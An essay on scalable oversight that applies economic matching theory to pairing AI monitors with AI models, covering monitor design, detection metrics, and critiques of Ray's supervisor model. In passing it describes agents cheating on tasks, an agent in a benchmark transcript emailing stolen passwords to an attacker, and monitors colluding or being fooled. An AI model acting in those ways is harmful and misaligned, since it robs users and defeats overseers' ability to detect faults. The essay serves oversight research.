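# Pairing capable monitors with capable models in scalable oversight

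## What it means to pair a monitor with a model

An AI developer usually has several models, some more capable than others, and can have one check another's work. A small, cheap model might review everything a large one does and flag anything that looks wrong, or the large model might check the small one. Four checkers can be matched one-to-one with four models in twenty-four ways, and the developer has to pick one.

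A monitor is a model that examines another model's actions, reasoning or answers and reports problems. The model it examines is called the monitored model, or an agent when it acts through tools such as a web browser or an email account. Developers use models as monitors because people cannot keep up with the work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act faster than anyone can review, or work in a field the reviewer does not know. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, adds that supervision becomes harder as the capability gap widens, that is, as the monitored model gets further ahead of whoever checks it.

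Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted over time. Amodei and colleagues (2016), as quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training a model, where the limit was people's time. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) focused more on ability, describing the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. This is hard even for a supervisor with unlimited time. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the supervisors are themselves AI systems, less capable than the ones they oversee. Scalable oversight can be defined broadly enough to cover all three uses, as methods for supervising AI systems whose work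 the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided.

One such method, debate, has two models argue opposing answers before a judge, usually a person or a model weaker than both. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how the debaters break a hard question into disagreements small enough for a limited judge to settle. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to confirm that the contract does what the client wanted, but a model trained to find flaws can point to a few bad lines, which the lawyer can judge quickly. Debate works only if getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one, which Shah and colleagues treat as an open question. It also complicates the choice of pairs, because the developer has to match the debaters with each other and then find a judge for both.

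### What a monitor sees

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three design choices: which part of the record it sees, when it gives a verdict, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. In their tests, the score runs from 1 to 10, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold. One of their transcripts shows why it matters when the monitor gives a verdict. The agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 25 could still prevent the theft, but an alarm at message 71 would be too late.

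The record a monitor reads may contain the agent's actions, its finished answers, or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) sorts monitors by what they read. A prompt-only monitor reads only the request. An output monitor reads the request and judges the final answer or action in that context. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the request and the reasoning, and uses them to predict whether the output will have the property the developer is worried about.

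A monitor can often learn more from an agent's reasoning than from its actions. Shah and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which agents that cheated on their tasks often wrote about the cheat in their reasoning, and a monitor that read the reasoning clearly outperformed one that saw only the actions. However, Pramod and colleagues report a finding by Arike and colleagues (2026) that monitors often do better when they see less. A comparison of two monitors therefore has to give both the same information, or differences in their performance may come from what they saw rather than how capable they are.

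### How to score a monitor

The detection rate is the share of bad work that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of good work that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

A third measure, the AUC (for "area under the curve"), combines the detection rate and the false positive rate. Both rates rise as the developer lowers the alarm threshold, and the AUC is the area under the curve that plots the first against the second. It equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen piece of bad work a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen piece of good work, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on attacks in which a malicious instruction reached the agent through one of its tools. Monitors that judged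 the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for monitors that judged the content of the conversation.

The AUC gives weight to thresholds that no developer would use. A deployer can stop or review only a small part of its harmless traffic, so Pramod and colleagues also report the detection rate with the false positive rate held below 10%. Where misuse is rare, even a false positive rate near 10% produces far more false alarms than detections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 transcripts in 10,000 contain misuse, and that a monitor detects 90% of them at a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 9 transcripts that contain misuse and 999 harmless ones.

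### Three questions about strength

The advice to match strong monitors with strong models can answer any of three questions that people often confuse. A developer may want to know whether a stronger monitor does better than a weaker one on a given model. It may have a fixed set of monitors and want to know how to assign them to a set of models. Or it may have a fixed budget and want to know whether to use it for a stronger monitor or for more checks by a weaker one.

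Whether a stronger monitor does better on a given model has to be measured. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then had each one judge the solutions from all 15. On average, the better a model was at solving the problems, the better it was at judging solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard problems, extra ability helped little. In mathematics, the judges' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

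A monitoring budget can go to several readings by a weak monitor or one reading by a stronger monitor. Repeated readings by the same monitor are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that lacks the knowledge to detect a fault will miss it every time. If the readings were independent, a monitor that catches 20% of a model's faults in one reading would catch 59% in four, about as many as a monitor with a 60% detection rate would catch in one. False alarms would also accumulate, and a false positive rate of 5% per reading would become 19% over four.

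Using both monitors may be better than choosing between them. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a policy for combining a cheap check that scores each answer with an expensive one to be used sparingly. If the cheap check's scores are calibrated, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the expensive check would approve, the best policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores, and use the expensive check on those in between. Calibration alone does not make the cheap check useful. A check that gave every answer the average approval rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the developer decide which answers to accept. Shah and colleagues favour a similar arrangement for monitoring, in which small classifiers look at outputs first and send potential problems to slower, more reliable monitors. Under such a scheme, the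 developer assigns the strong monitor to doubtful cases from any model rather than pairing it with a particular one.

### Why the better monitor does not settle the assignment

The remaining case is assigning a fixed set of monitors to a fixed set of models. In this example, there are two monitors and two models, and each monitor is assigned to a different model. The tables show the share of each model's faults that each monitor catches at the same false positive rate. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

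| First case | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor | 90% | 60% |
| Weak monitor | 70% | 20% |

Assortative pairing assigns the strongest monitor to the strongest model, the second strongest to the second strongest, and so on. If each model here commits one fault, this pairing catches an expected 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 faults. Mixed pairing reverses the assignment, with the strongest monitor on the weakest model, and catches fewer faults, an expected 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10.

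| Second case | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor | 90% | 60% |
| Weak monitor | 50% | 35% |

Only the weak monitor's rates have changed. Assortative pairing now yields 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and mixed pairing yields 0.90 + 0.35 = 1.25, so mixed pairing is better.

The strong monitor beats the weak one on both models in both tables, so the choice of which model to pair it with depends on where its advantage is larger. In the first table, replacing the weak monitor with the strong one gains 20 percentage points on the weak model and 40 on the strong model. A better monitor adds more value when the model is also better, which economists call complementarity. In the second table, the same replacement gains 40 points on the weak model and only 25 on the strong one, so complementarity fails and the strong monitor should be paired with the weak model.

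These sums give equal weight to faults in either model. A developer may well give more weight to faults in the stronger model, for instance because it has given that model access to more dangerous tools. In the second table, assortative pairing does better than mixed pairing once a fault in the strong model has more than 1.6 times the weight of a fault in the weak one. Complementarity has to hold for the value of what the monitor catches, which depends only partly on detection rates.

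The calculations also assume that the strong monitor, though easy to copy, is too expensive or too slow to run on all the work. A developer that could run it on both models would catch 1.50 faults in either table and wouldn't need to choose which model it should monitor.

### Becker's result

The general rule comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1973 theory of who marries whom. Safak (2020) restates it in *Matching Multidimensional Types*. A planner pairs the members of two groups, each described by a single number, to maximize the pairs' total output. If a higher number on one side always raises the marginal contribution of the other side, the only best arrangement pairs highest with highest, then next with next. If it always lowers that contribution, the only best arrangement pairs highest with lowest, and so on. Economists call these positive and negative assortative matching. Chade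 and Eeckhout (2018), in *Matching information*, describe the negative kind as pairing the best expert with the worst and the second best with the second worst.

A short argument shows why. Write D(m, a) for the value of putting a monitor of strength m on a model of strength a. Complementarity means that replacing a monitor m with a stronger monitor m′ always gains more on a stronger model a′ than on a weaker model a:

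D(m′, a′) − D(m, a′) > D(m′, a) − D(m, a).

Suppose some arrangement puts m′ on the weaker model a and m on the stronger model a′. Swapping the two monitors adds the left-hand side of the inequality to the total and subtracts the right-hand side, so the total rises. The planner can repeat this until no such pair remains, which gives assortative pairing. If the inequality is reversed, the same procedure leads to mixed pairing. For a smooth function, the condition is that the cross-derivative ∂²D/∂m∂a is positive. *A Theory of Marriage* (Becker, 1974) uses this form.

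Becker also gives a numerical example in which choosing the most productive household first lowers total output. One man would produce a household output of 8 with the first of two women and 4 with the second; another man would produce 9 and 7. The best arrangement leaves out the household that produces 9, because 8 + 7 is greater than 9 + 4. A developer that chose its best single pair first and then paired the remaining monitors and models could make the same mistake. In the first table above, the strong monitor on the weak model has the highest detection rate of any pair, but it is part of the worse arrangement.

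We can't tell from Becker's theorem whether real monitors and models are complements. Saunders and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), observed that larger models are better critics but that their own work is harder to criticise. Zhou and colleagues tested a full grid of pairs, which shows how these opposing tendencies combine. Their "true negative rate" is a detection rate, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong models carried an early mistake through a consistent argument.

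Their evidence on complementarity is unfavourable. As the models being checked grew stronger, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost some of its lead as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which is the pattern in the second table. GPT-4o's checks helped weak to medium-strength models most. On one band of fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

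This supports mixed pairing, but only to a limited extent. The lead narrowed because both verifiers were failing, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points on strong models' answers. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and every task had a single checkable answer. A monitor able to follow a strong model's argument could have its largest lead on strong models' answers, while even a weak monitor caught a weak model's crude errors. That would match the pattern in the first table. Complementarity may well hold over one range of capability and fail over another.

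### Capability, similarity and objectives

Becker's rule needs one number for each monitor, but several properties of a monitor matter. Its capability determines whether it can recognise a fault. Its similarity to the monitored model matters because similar models may have correlated errors, meaning that they are wrong on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Its objectives matter because it could recognise a fault and not report it; collusion is the case where a monitor knowingly passes bad work by the model it monitors. A low detection rate does not show which of these is responsible, and the remedies differ. Making a monitor more capable does not stop it from colluding. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise lists capability and freedom from collusion as separate conditions for catching harmful behaviour, and adds resistance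 to misleading reasoning, which can fool a monitor even when nobody intends it.

Safak shows that matching on several properties can force a trade-off between them. Suppose two firms have cognitive and social skill levels of (10, 10) and (20, 20), and two workers have (10, 20) and (20, 10). Either pairing sorts one skill correctly and the other wrongly. A developer faces a similar trade-off if its most capable monitor is also the one most closely related to its most capable model.

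A trusted monitor is one we have good reason to believe reports honestly, often because it is too weak to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. An untrusted monitor is one whose honesty nobody has established, and it is often as capable as the monitored model, or a copy of it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) explains that developers turn to isolated copies of the stronger model when a trusted monitor cannot understand its reasoning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI monitors in general carry the same risks as the agents they watch. The Singapore Consensus lists an alternative as a research frontier, in which people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" jointly monitor smarter, untrusted systems.

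## Ray's model: the best supervisors for the best agents

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, argues that a better supervisor gains more by supervising better agents, a question Becker's theorem does not settle. Ray uses an economic model in which AI agents and their AI supervisor respond to pay, and concludes in the abstract that "it is efficient to match the best supervisors with the best worker agents". This conclusion follows from the model's formulas. However, the model is about getting agents to work hard, so it is much less useful to a developer worried about agents doing harm than the abstract suggests.

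### Agents, a supervisor and a noisy measure

In the model, a system designer hires n identical agents. Each agent chooses its effort e, which stands for any costly resource it puts into the task, such as computing power. Effort costs the agent ½ce², so each extra unit costs more than the last. A better agent has a lower c. One unit of effort produces one unit of output, which the designer sells at price q.

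The designer cannot observe effort. It has only a noisy measure of what the whole team produced:

y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + ε.

The error ε has mean zero and variance G(n)σ²/m. Here σ² is the basic uncertainty of measurement, and G(n) grows faster and faster with team size n, since larger teams are harder to assess. The supervisor's monitoring effort is m (in Becker's inequality above, m was the monitor's strength). Doubling this effort halves the variance. Monitoring costs the supervisor km, and a better supervisor has a lower k.

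An agent receives a fixed sum plus a bonus of b for each unit of y, and the supervisor receives a fixed sum plus β for each unit. Ray assumes that the agents and the supervisor are all risk-averse, so they value an uncertain payment at its average minus r/2 times its variance. This is an odd assumption about software, but Ray's reason is that a very low payoff might exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down.

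The designer sets the fixed sums just high enough for the agents and the supervisor to take part. It therefore pays for all the effort, monitoring and risk, and keeps the rest of the revenue as profit.

### Why noise weakens incentives

An agent adds effort until the next unit would cost it as much as the bonus pays, which gives e = b/c. If measurement were perfect, the designer would set the bonus equal to the price q. With a noisy measure, a bonus also makes the agent's pay uncertain, and the designer has to compensate each agent for that risk by (r/2)b²G(n)σ²/m. This compensation grows with the square of the bonus, so the designer stops short of q. The best bonus is

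b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²/m).

If the noise term rcG(n)σ²/m equals 1, the bonus is half the price. If the supervisor then doubles its monitoring, the noise term falls to ½ and the bonus rises to two-thirds of the price, so the agents work harder.

More monitoring makes the supervisor's pay steadier but does not raise its average. A risk-averse supervisor values steadier pay, so it chooses m = βσ√(rG(n)/2k). To get more monitoring, the designer has to raise β, which exposes the supervisor to more risk. At the chosen m, compensating the supervisor for that risk costs exactly km, the same as the monitoring itself, so the designer pays 2km in total for m units of monitoring.

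Solving for the best β and substituting it back, Ray obtains the agents' bonus and the designer's profit for a team of n:

b = q − 2cσ√(rkG(n)/n), and Π(n) = nb²/2c.

### Why better supervision is worth more with better agents

Better agents have a lower c, so the formula gives them a higher bonus. More of their pay then depends on the noisy measure, which makes accuracy more valuable, so the designer buys more monitoring for them. Since m units cost 2km, a small fall in k saves the designer 2m per unit of k. The saving is largest on the team with the better agents, where the designer was buying the most monitoring, and this is complementarity in Becker's sense.

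Ray asserts the matching result in the abstract, the introduction and the closing lines of the second section, but does not set out this argument for it or state it as a numbered proposition. Ray writes in the introduction that the third section will derive the complementarity, but that section contains only formulas and simulations that vary one parameter at a time. Ray comes closest to a derivation when comparing a supervisor with a fixed mechanical monitor and noting that the supervisor is especially valuable when the agents are good. This does not compare a better supervisor with a worse one. The calculations below derive the result from Ray's published formulas, using invented numbers.

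### When the designer can choose the team size

Ray gives a closed formula for profit when G(n) = An^γ, with γ above 1, and the designer picks the most profitable team size:

Π* = (q²/2c) · ((γ − 1)/γ)² · (q / (2γcσ√(Ark)))^(2/(γ − 1)).

Collecting the powers of c and k gives Π* = K · c^(−(γ+1)/(γ−1)) · k^(−1/(γ−1)), where K is positive and contains neither cost. The cross-derivative is

∂²Π*/∂c∂k = K · (γ + 1)/(γ − 1)² · c^(−2γ/(γ−1)) · k^(−γ/(γ−1)),

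which is positive. A lower cost is better on both sides, and reversing both scales leaves the sign of a cross-derivative unchanged, so Becker's condition for assortative pairing holds.

With γ = 2 the formula reduces to Π* = q⁴/(128Arσ²c³k), so profit is proportional to 1/(c³k). If two supervisors have monitoring costs (k) of 1 and 2, and two kinds of agent have effort costs (c) of 1 and 2, pairing the better supervisor with the better agents yields a relative profit of 1, and pairing the worse supervisor with the worse agents yields 1/16, for a total of 1.0625. With mixed pairing, the better agents yield ½ and the worse agents yield ⅛, for a total of 0.625. Assortative pairing is therefore 70% more profitable.

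Most of that large advantage comes from an assumption that has little to do with matching. The article's main theorem, which Ray calls an invariance property, is that with this form of G(n) the best bonus is q(γ − 1)/γ whatever the values of c, k, r and σ. A designer who can change the team size therefore uses a better supervisor's extra accuracy to run a larger team on the same bonus, not to strengthen the agents' incentives.

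The effect on team size is big. With the price q at 10 and Arσ² at ¼, the formulas give the following, allowing fractions of an agent.

| Supervisor and agents | Best team size | Profit at that size | Profit with 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better supervisor, better agents | 25 | 312.5 | 128.0 |
| Worse supervisor, better agents | 12.5 | 156.3 | 102.9 |
| Better supervisor, worse agents | 6.25 | 39.1 | 36.0 |
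| Worse supervisor, worse agents | 3.125 | 19.5 | 18.9 |

When team sizes are free, assortative pairing uses 25 of the better agents and mixed pairing uses only 12.5. In Becker's problem, by contrast, both groups are fixed and the planner only rearranges them. If the designer could have as many of the better agents as it liked, it should assign them to both supervisors and not use the worse ones. In the units of the earlier example, that would yield 1 + ½ = 1.5, compared with 1.0625 from assortative pairing.

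Something has to stop the designer from doing this, and the natural candidate is price. Ray mentions in the introduction that better agents are more expensive, but the published formulas set the value of every agent's outside option to zero. Ray promises in a footnote to relax this assumption in the third section, but no formula there does.

### When the team size is fixed

A fixed team size makes for a fairer test. Substituting the bonus formula into Π(n) = nb²/2c and multiplying out gives

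Π(n) = nq²/2c − 2qσ√(nrkG(n)) + 2rσ²G(n)ck.

Only the last term contains both c and k, so the cross-derivative is 2rσ²G(n). This is positive for any team size, and G(n) no longer has to be a power function. The only condition is that the bonus stays above zero, which Ray also assumes. The matching result therefore holds even if teams don't grow.

In the last column of the table, where every team has four agents, assortative pairing earns 146.9 and mixed pairing earns 138.9, so the advantage of assortative pairing has shrunk from 70% to about 6%.

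In the four-agent teams, the better supervisor is worth more with better agents because the designer had been spending more on their team to deal with noise. Replacing the worse supervisor with the better one raises every agent's effort by the same 0.83 units, which adds about 33 to either team's revenue. The extra effort costs 25.1 in the team of better agents and 17.1 in the team of worse agents, but the designer saves 17.1 on risk and monitoring in the better team and only 1.1 in the worse one.

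### An older result about human managers

The idea predates AI agents. *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations* (Liang, Rajan and Ray, 2008) models a company that chooses its team size, monitoring and pay contracts together. Its abstract reports complementarity "between worker talent and managerial monitoring ability". It also reports that the best level of performance pay is sometimes unaffected by most features of the environment, which is the invariance property again.

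Liang, Rajan and Ray extended their 2008 model to several managers in *Performance monitoring by managerial teams* (2016). The 2016 paper follows the main set-up of the 2008 paper, which it describes as covering the "potential matching of worker and manager abilities" under a single manager. With one manager, its equations for the workers' costs, the manager's costs and the measurement noise are the same as those in Ray's 2025 article. Ray's reference list includes neither of the earlier papers.

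Ray argues that the model applies to AI agents in a distinctive way because the agents keep learning, a supervisor uses computing power to get a clearer signal, and risk aversion represents operational constraints rather than human psychology. But Ray also writes that the economic framework is unchanged from classical team theory and that only its interpretation and implications differ. The same mathematics would apply to a call centre staffed by people. The article reports no experiment with AI agents, and Ray leaves empirical tests to future research.

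### What "better" leaves out

The case for pairing strong supervisors with strong agents depends on what "strong" means. In Ray's model, a better agent exerts effort more easily, and a better supervisor monitors more easily. Developers who call a model more capable usually mean something else, such as that it can solve harder problems. Such a model may also make subtler mistakes or be better at hiding what it does. The parameter c doesn't capture these differences, and an agent's c has no effect on how hard its work is to measure.

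The result can hold even when better agents are also harder to monitor. If both supervisors' costs in the first example were five times higher on the better agents (5 and 10 instead of 1 and 2), assortative pairing would yield 0.2 + 0.0625 = 0.2625 and mixed pairing 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225. Assortative pairing still yields more because the better supervisor is still twice as efficient on the better agents and those agents are still more profitable.

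The result reverses if the better supervisor loses its lead on better agents. Suppose both supervisors have a cost of 10 on the better agents, because neither can really follow their work, while their costs on the worse agents remain 1 and 2. The better agents now yield 0.1 under either supervisor. Assortative pairing yields 0.1625 and mixed pairing 0.225. Zhou and colleagues observed this pattern when GPT-4o's lead over a smaller verifier narrowed on strong models' answers. Ray rules it out by giving each supervisor a single cost k that applies to every agent.

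The noise formula also rules out supervisors who stay inaccurate however much they monitor. Because the variance is G(n)σ²/m, enough monitoring effort makes any measurement as accurate as the designer wants, whoever supplies it, and a weak supervisor only costs more. Real monitors have not behaved like this on hard problems. In mathematics, the judges Zhou and colleagues tested levelled off at around 65% accuracy. Running such a judge for longer may not help if it lacks the knowledge to spot the errors.

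### Measuring effort is different from finding harm

The supervisor in this model only reduces the random error in an estimate of the team's output, so that pay follows effort more closely. It does not read transcripts, flag or block actions, or report agents. The agents can raise their measured output only by doing useful work. They cannot fake results or do damage while appearing productive.

A customer-service agent might resolve many complaints and also send customers' details to an outsider. A more accurate count of resolved complaints would correctly show that the agent is working hard, and the designer could then safely give it a stronger bonus. The theft would not appear in the count or in the designer's profit. Ray's complementarity concerns the accuracy of the count, and it does not imply that a better monitor adds more to the chance of discovering the theft when the agent is better.

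The supervisor in Ray's model cannot collude, since its only choice is how much monitoring to supply. The designer maximizes profit, so a fault matters only as far as it costs money. A developer who would give up some profit to avoid a rare disaster has a different objective, and the cross-derivatives of profit and safety may differ in sign.

Ray acknowledges that the model assumes identical agents within a team, money as the only incentive, and similar tasks and risks for all agents, and describes the simulations as stylised. For teams of mixed ability, Ray conjectures that the best team size would respond to changes in the same direction as before, but concedes that invariance is unlikely to hold exactly and that there is no closed formula to prove the rest. Because it assumes identical agents, the derivation above can only compare whole teams. It cannot show how one supervisor should divide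 its attention between a strong agent and a weak one in the same team.

### Why a preference for safety reduces monitoring

Ray tries to bring safety into the model by treating a high value of the risk-aversion parameter r as a strong preference for safety. In the simulations, profit falls as r rises, as one might expect, but the supervisor's bonus and monitoring effort also fall, which Ray calls surprising. Larger teams are riskier, so the designer responds by shrinking the team, which then needs less supervision.

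Out of context, this could sound as though a more cautious designer supervises its agents less closely. Ray's formulas do not support that reading. Dividing total monitoring by team size gives

m*/n* = q²(γ − 1)/(4γ²ck),

and r does not appear in it. With γ = 2, doubling r halves the number of agents and halves total monitoring, so each remaining agent gets as much as before. With a fixed team, a higher r increases monitoring as long as the agents' bonus is above half the price. It is true of the better agents under either supervisor in the four-agent example.

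A more basic problem with using r in this way is that it measures how much the agents and the supervisor dislike variation in their own pay. A designer worried about a catastrophe cares about what the agents might do to other people, and an agent can have steady pay while doing something dangerous. Ray's discussion of limitations lists AI safety among the considerations the model leaves out. The finding is best read as one about team size. Where risk grows quickly with the number of agents, running fewer can be a better response than monitoring them more intensively.

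### A model can be copied

The matching problem exists because a good supervisor can be in only one place. This is a reasonable assumption for human managers, but a developer with an excellent monitoring model can start another instance of it.

Developers already build teams this way. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) compares teams made up only of copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with teams in which one Sol instance leads 2 to 16 copies of a cheaper model, Luna. In the invented example above with costs of 1 and 2, copying the better supervisor would raise the total yield to 1 + ⅛ = 1.125, compared with 1.0625 for assortative pairing. No assignment of the two original supervisors yields as much, and the worse supervisor would have no work.

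Copies of a model still use computing power, and copies of a strong model use more. When sixteen Luna workers helped with planning, the Sol-led team came within 1.4 points of the all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Each fixed-size team was run only once, and the experiment tested ways of dividing up coding work, not how well Sol monitors Luna. It does show that using a strong model in every position may be poor value. This is hard to see in Ray's model, where better agents cost no more than worse ones.

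Extra checkers can also stop helping. When the Luna workers' job was verification, the teams improved as the number of workers rose from two to four, then levelled off. In Liang and colleagues' 2016 model, managers who share a team free-ride on each other's monitoring, so two identical managers on the same bonus rate together monitor only as much as one would alone. Software with no budget of its own to protect has no such reason to monitor less, but a more likely problem for copies of a model is that they all overlook the same things.

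If the monitor can be copied, the decision becomes how much monitoring to buy for each team, and here part of Ray's conclusion survives. Take the two teams of four agents again and suppose the company has 28 units of monitoring effort to divide between them, all from copies of the same supervisor. For a given m, the agents' best bonus yields a profit, before the cost of supervision, of

nq²m / (2c(m + rcG(n)σ²)).

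The last unit of monitoring should add the same profit in both teams, which happens when the better agents get 16 units and the worse ones get 12. The better agents should therefore be supervised more closely, at least where supervision means measuring effort accurately. This recommendation is about how much to spend on monitoring each team, and it doesn't require ranking the supervisors.

Computing power stays scarce, and so does time, because a monitor that has to approve an action before it happens delays the agent, however many copies are available. Trust also stays scarce, because if nobody has established that a monitor reports honestly, a thousand copies of it are no more trustworthy than one. A developer that has only a few trusted monitors, all of them weak, would still face an assignment problem. Ray's k ranks supervisors by the cost of their monitoring effort and doesn't account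 for whether the designer can believe what they report.

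## Other economic models and why their answers differ

Ray's model favours matching the best supervisors with the best agents. Other economic models of similar problems give different answers, partly because they match different things. Two of the models below match one party with another that it helps or checks, as a monitor checks an AI model. The other three match members of the same team, such as workers who share a performance measure or experts who pool their opinions. The team results can guide a developer choosing several monitors for a panel, but they don't directly show which monitor to assign to which AI model.

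### Workers who pass up the hard cases

In a knowledge hierarchy, a model introduced by the economist Luis Garicano in 2000, workers deal with routine problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use it to study how AI changes firms. A worker's knowledge z is the share of problems it can solve alone. Each request for help takes h units of the solver's time, so a solver with one unit of time can serve

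n(z) = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. A solver with knowledge s raises the share of problems solved to s for every worker, and the team's output is s·n(z).

Because s multiplies n(z), a better solver raises output more when paired with better workers. Suppose h is 0.5, and a firm has eight workers who can each solve 75% of problems and four who can each solve 50%. Each solver has just enough time to help one group. If one solver can solve 90% of problems and the other 80%, assigning the better solver to the better workers yields 0.9 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 10.4 solved problems, compared with 10.0 for the reverse assignment.

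Ide and Talamàs then add an AI system with a fixed level of knowledge, and assume computing power is plentiful compared with human time. If firms use the AI as a worker, no human worker knows more than it does, and the most knowledgeable humans supervise it. If they use it as a solver, it is the least knowledgeable solver and helps the least knowledgeable workers. Both assignments are assortative. No firm uses the AI in both roles, because the AI solver could solve only the problems the AI worker had already solved.

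This model is closer to monitoring than the team models are, but it assumes that workers know when they are stuck. A monitored model may give a wrong answer with complete confidence, or hide what it has done. If the solver had to check every answer, at h units of time each, it could serve 1/h workers however good they were. Better workers would no longer free the solver's time, so the reason for matching the best workers with the best solvers would disappear.

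### Agents who check one another

Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, ask which agents should check which when the person in charge, the principal, understands only part of the work. Each task is a point on a line, with the principal's own expertise at one end. Each task has a true answer, A or B, which an agent learns only by working. Two tasks a distance d apart have the same answer with probability ½ + ½e^(−λd), where λ sets how quickly tasks become unrelated with distance. The principal can therefore pay an agent a bonus when its answer matches the answer to a nearby task.

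An agent that shirks still has a 50% chance of agreeing by luck. To make work worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least 2ce^(λd), where c is the cost of effort. At that minimum, expected pay is c(1 + e^(λd)), which grows exponentially with the distance d of the check.

Agreement with a colleague also means little unless the colleague has worked, and two agents who check each other may both shirk because each expects the other to. Ichihashi and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest contract under which rational agents could only choose to work. They find that it arranges the checks in a chain. The principal checks the agent whose task is closest to the principal's own expertise. That agent is then sure to work, so its answer can be used to check the next agent, and so on. The agents easiest for the principal to check have the most authority over the others.

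With c = 1, λ = 2, and two agents at 0.5 and 1, their formulas give an expected pay of 7.4 for the chain, compared with 12.1 if the principal checks both agents directly. Securing the distant agent's effort first, then using its answer and the principal's to check the nearer agent, costs 10.9. Letting the agents check each other would cost only 6.3, but then both agents shirking is also an equilibrium, because neither would gain by working while the other shirks.

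The chain ranks agents by how familiar their work is to the principal, not by ability, since all of them have the same effort cost and find the true answer if they work. The result is therefore neither assortative nor mixed in Becker's sense. If stronger models' work were further from what people understand, a similar chain would have each model checked by the one just below it, though this goes beyond the paper. In the paper's model, "effort" includes reporting truthfully, and a large enough bonus always secures it. But if a developer could not secure honest reports from one AI model in the chain, it would have no credible check on the models after it.

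### Workers who share one performance measure

*Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2024) studies a different problem: how an employer with too many agents to check individually should divide them into monitoring teams. The employer learns only whether every member of a team completed its task, so it can see that a team failed but not who was responsible. Agents differ in their cost of effort. The best teams are equal in size, and each includes both low-cost and high-cost agents.

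Halac and colleagues illustrate this in a 2021 draft with four agents and two teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes its task with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it shirks, and that the cost of effort is 1 for two of the agents and 2 for the other two. An agent's effort raises its team's chance of success by 32 percentage points if its teammate works but only 16 if the teammate shirks, so in the second case the agent needs a bonus twice as large.

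To rule out the outcome in which agents shirk because they expect others to, the employer has to pay one member of each pair the double bonus, which makes that agent willing to work whatever its teammate does. The teammate can count on this and needs no premium. The premium is smaller for a low-cost agent. Each mixed pair has one low-cost agent to receive it, so expected pay totals 16. If the employer sorts the agents by cost, it has to pay one of the premiums to a high-cost agent, and the total rises to 18. A single team of four would cost 36. If the employer could trust the agents to coordinate on working, every grouping would cost 12.

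Here, as in Ray's model, a better agent is one with a lower cost of effort. Halac and colleagues find no general rule for agents who differ instead in how often they succeed when they work. With two types of agent, mixing is still best if the less able type is hardly more likely to succeed when it works than when it shirks.

They also consider tasks that come in a fixed order, so the employer can group only neighbours. The employer then tends to put high-cost agents in smaller teams and so monitors them more closely. Ray's designer instead buys more monitoring for the better agents.

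Secrecy can make the grouping matter less. If the employer could pick an agent at random to check individually after the work was done, it could pay the agents no more than if it trusted them to coordinate. Halac and colleagues consider the assumptions behind this strong, because agents can usually see which measurements exist. A developer that stores its agents' transcripts may be better able to check agents this way. Secrecy also helps in Ichihashi and colleagues' model, where ordinary contracts pull agents towards tasks the principal already understands, and confidential random assignment almost eliminates this distortion.

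The 2021 draft cites evidence about managers and workers, who are closer to monitors and models. Adhvaryu and colleagues (2020) found that a large garment manufacturer in India tended to match its better managers with its weaker workers, although matching them with stronger workers would have been better for revenue. According to a survey of managers, the aim was for every team to meet a minimum standard.

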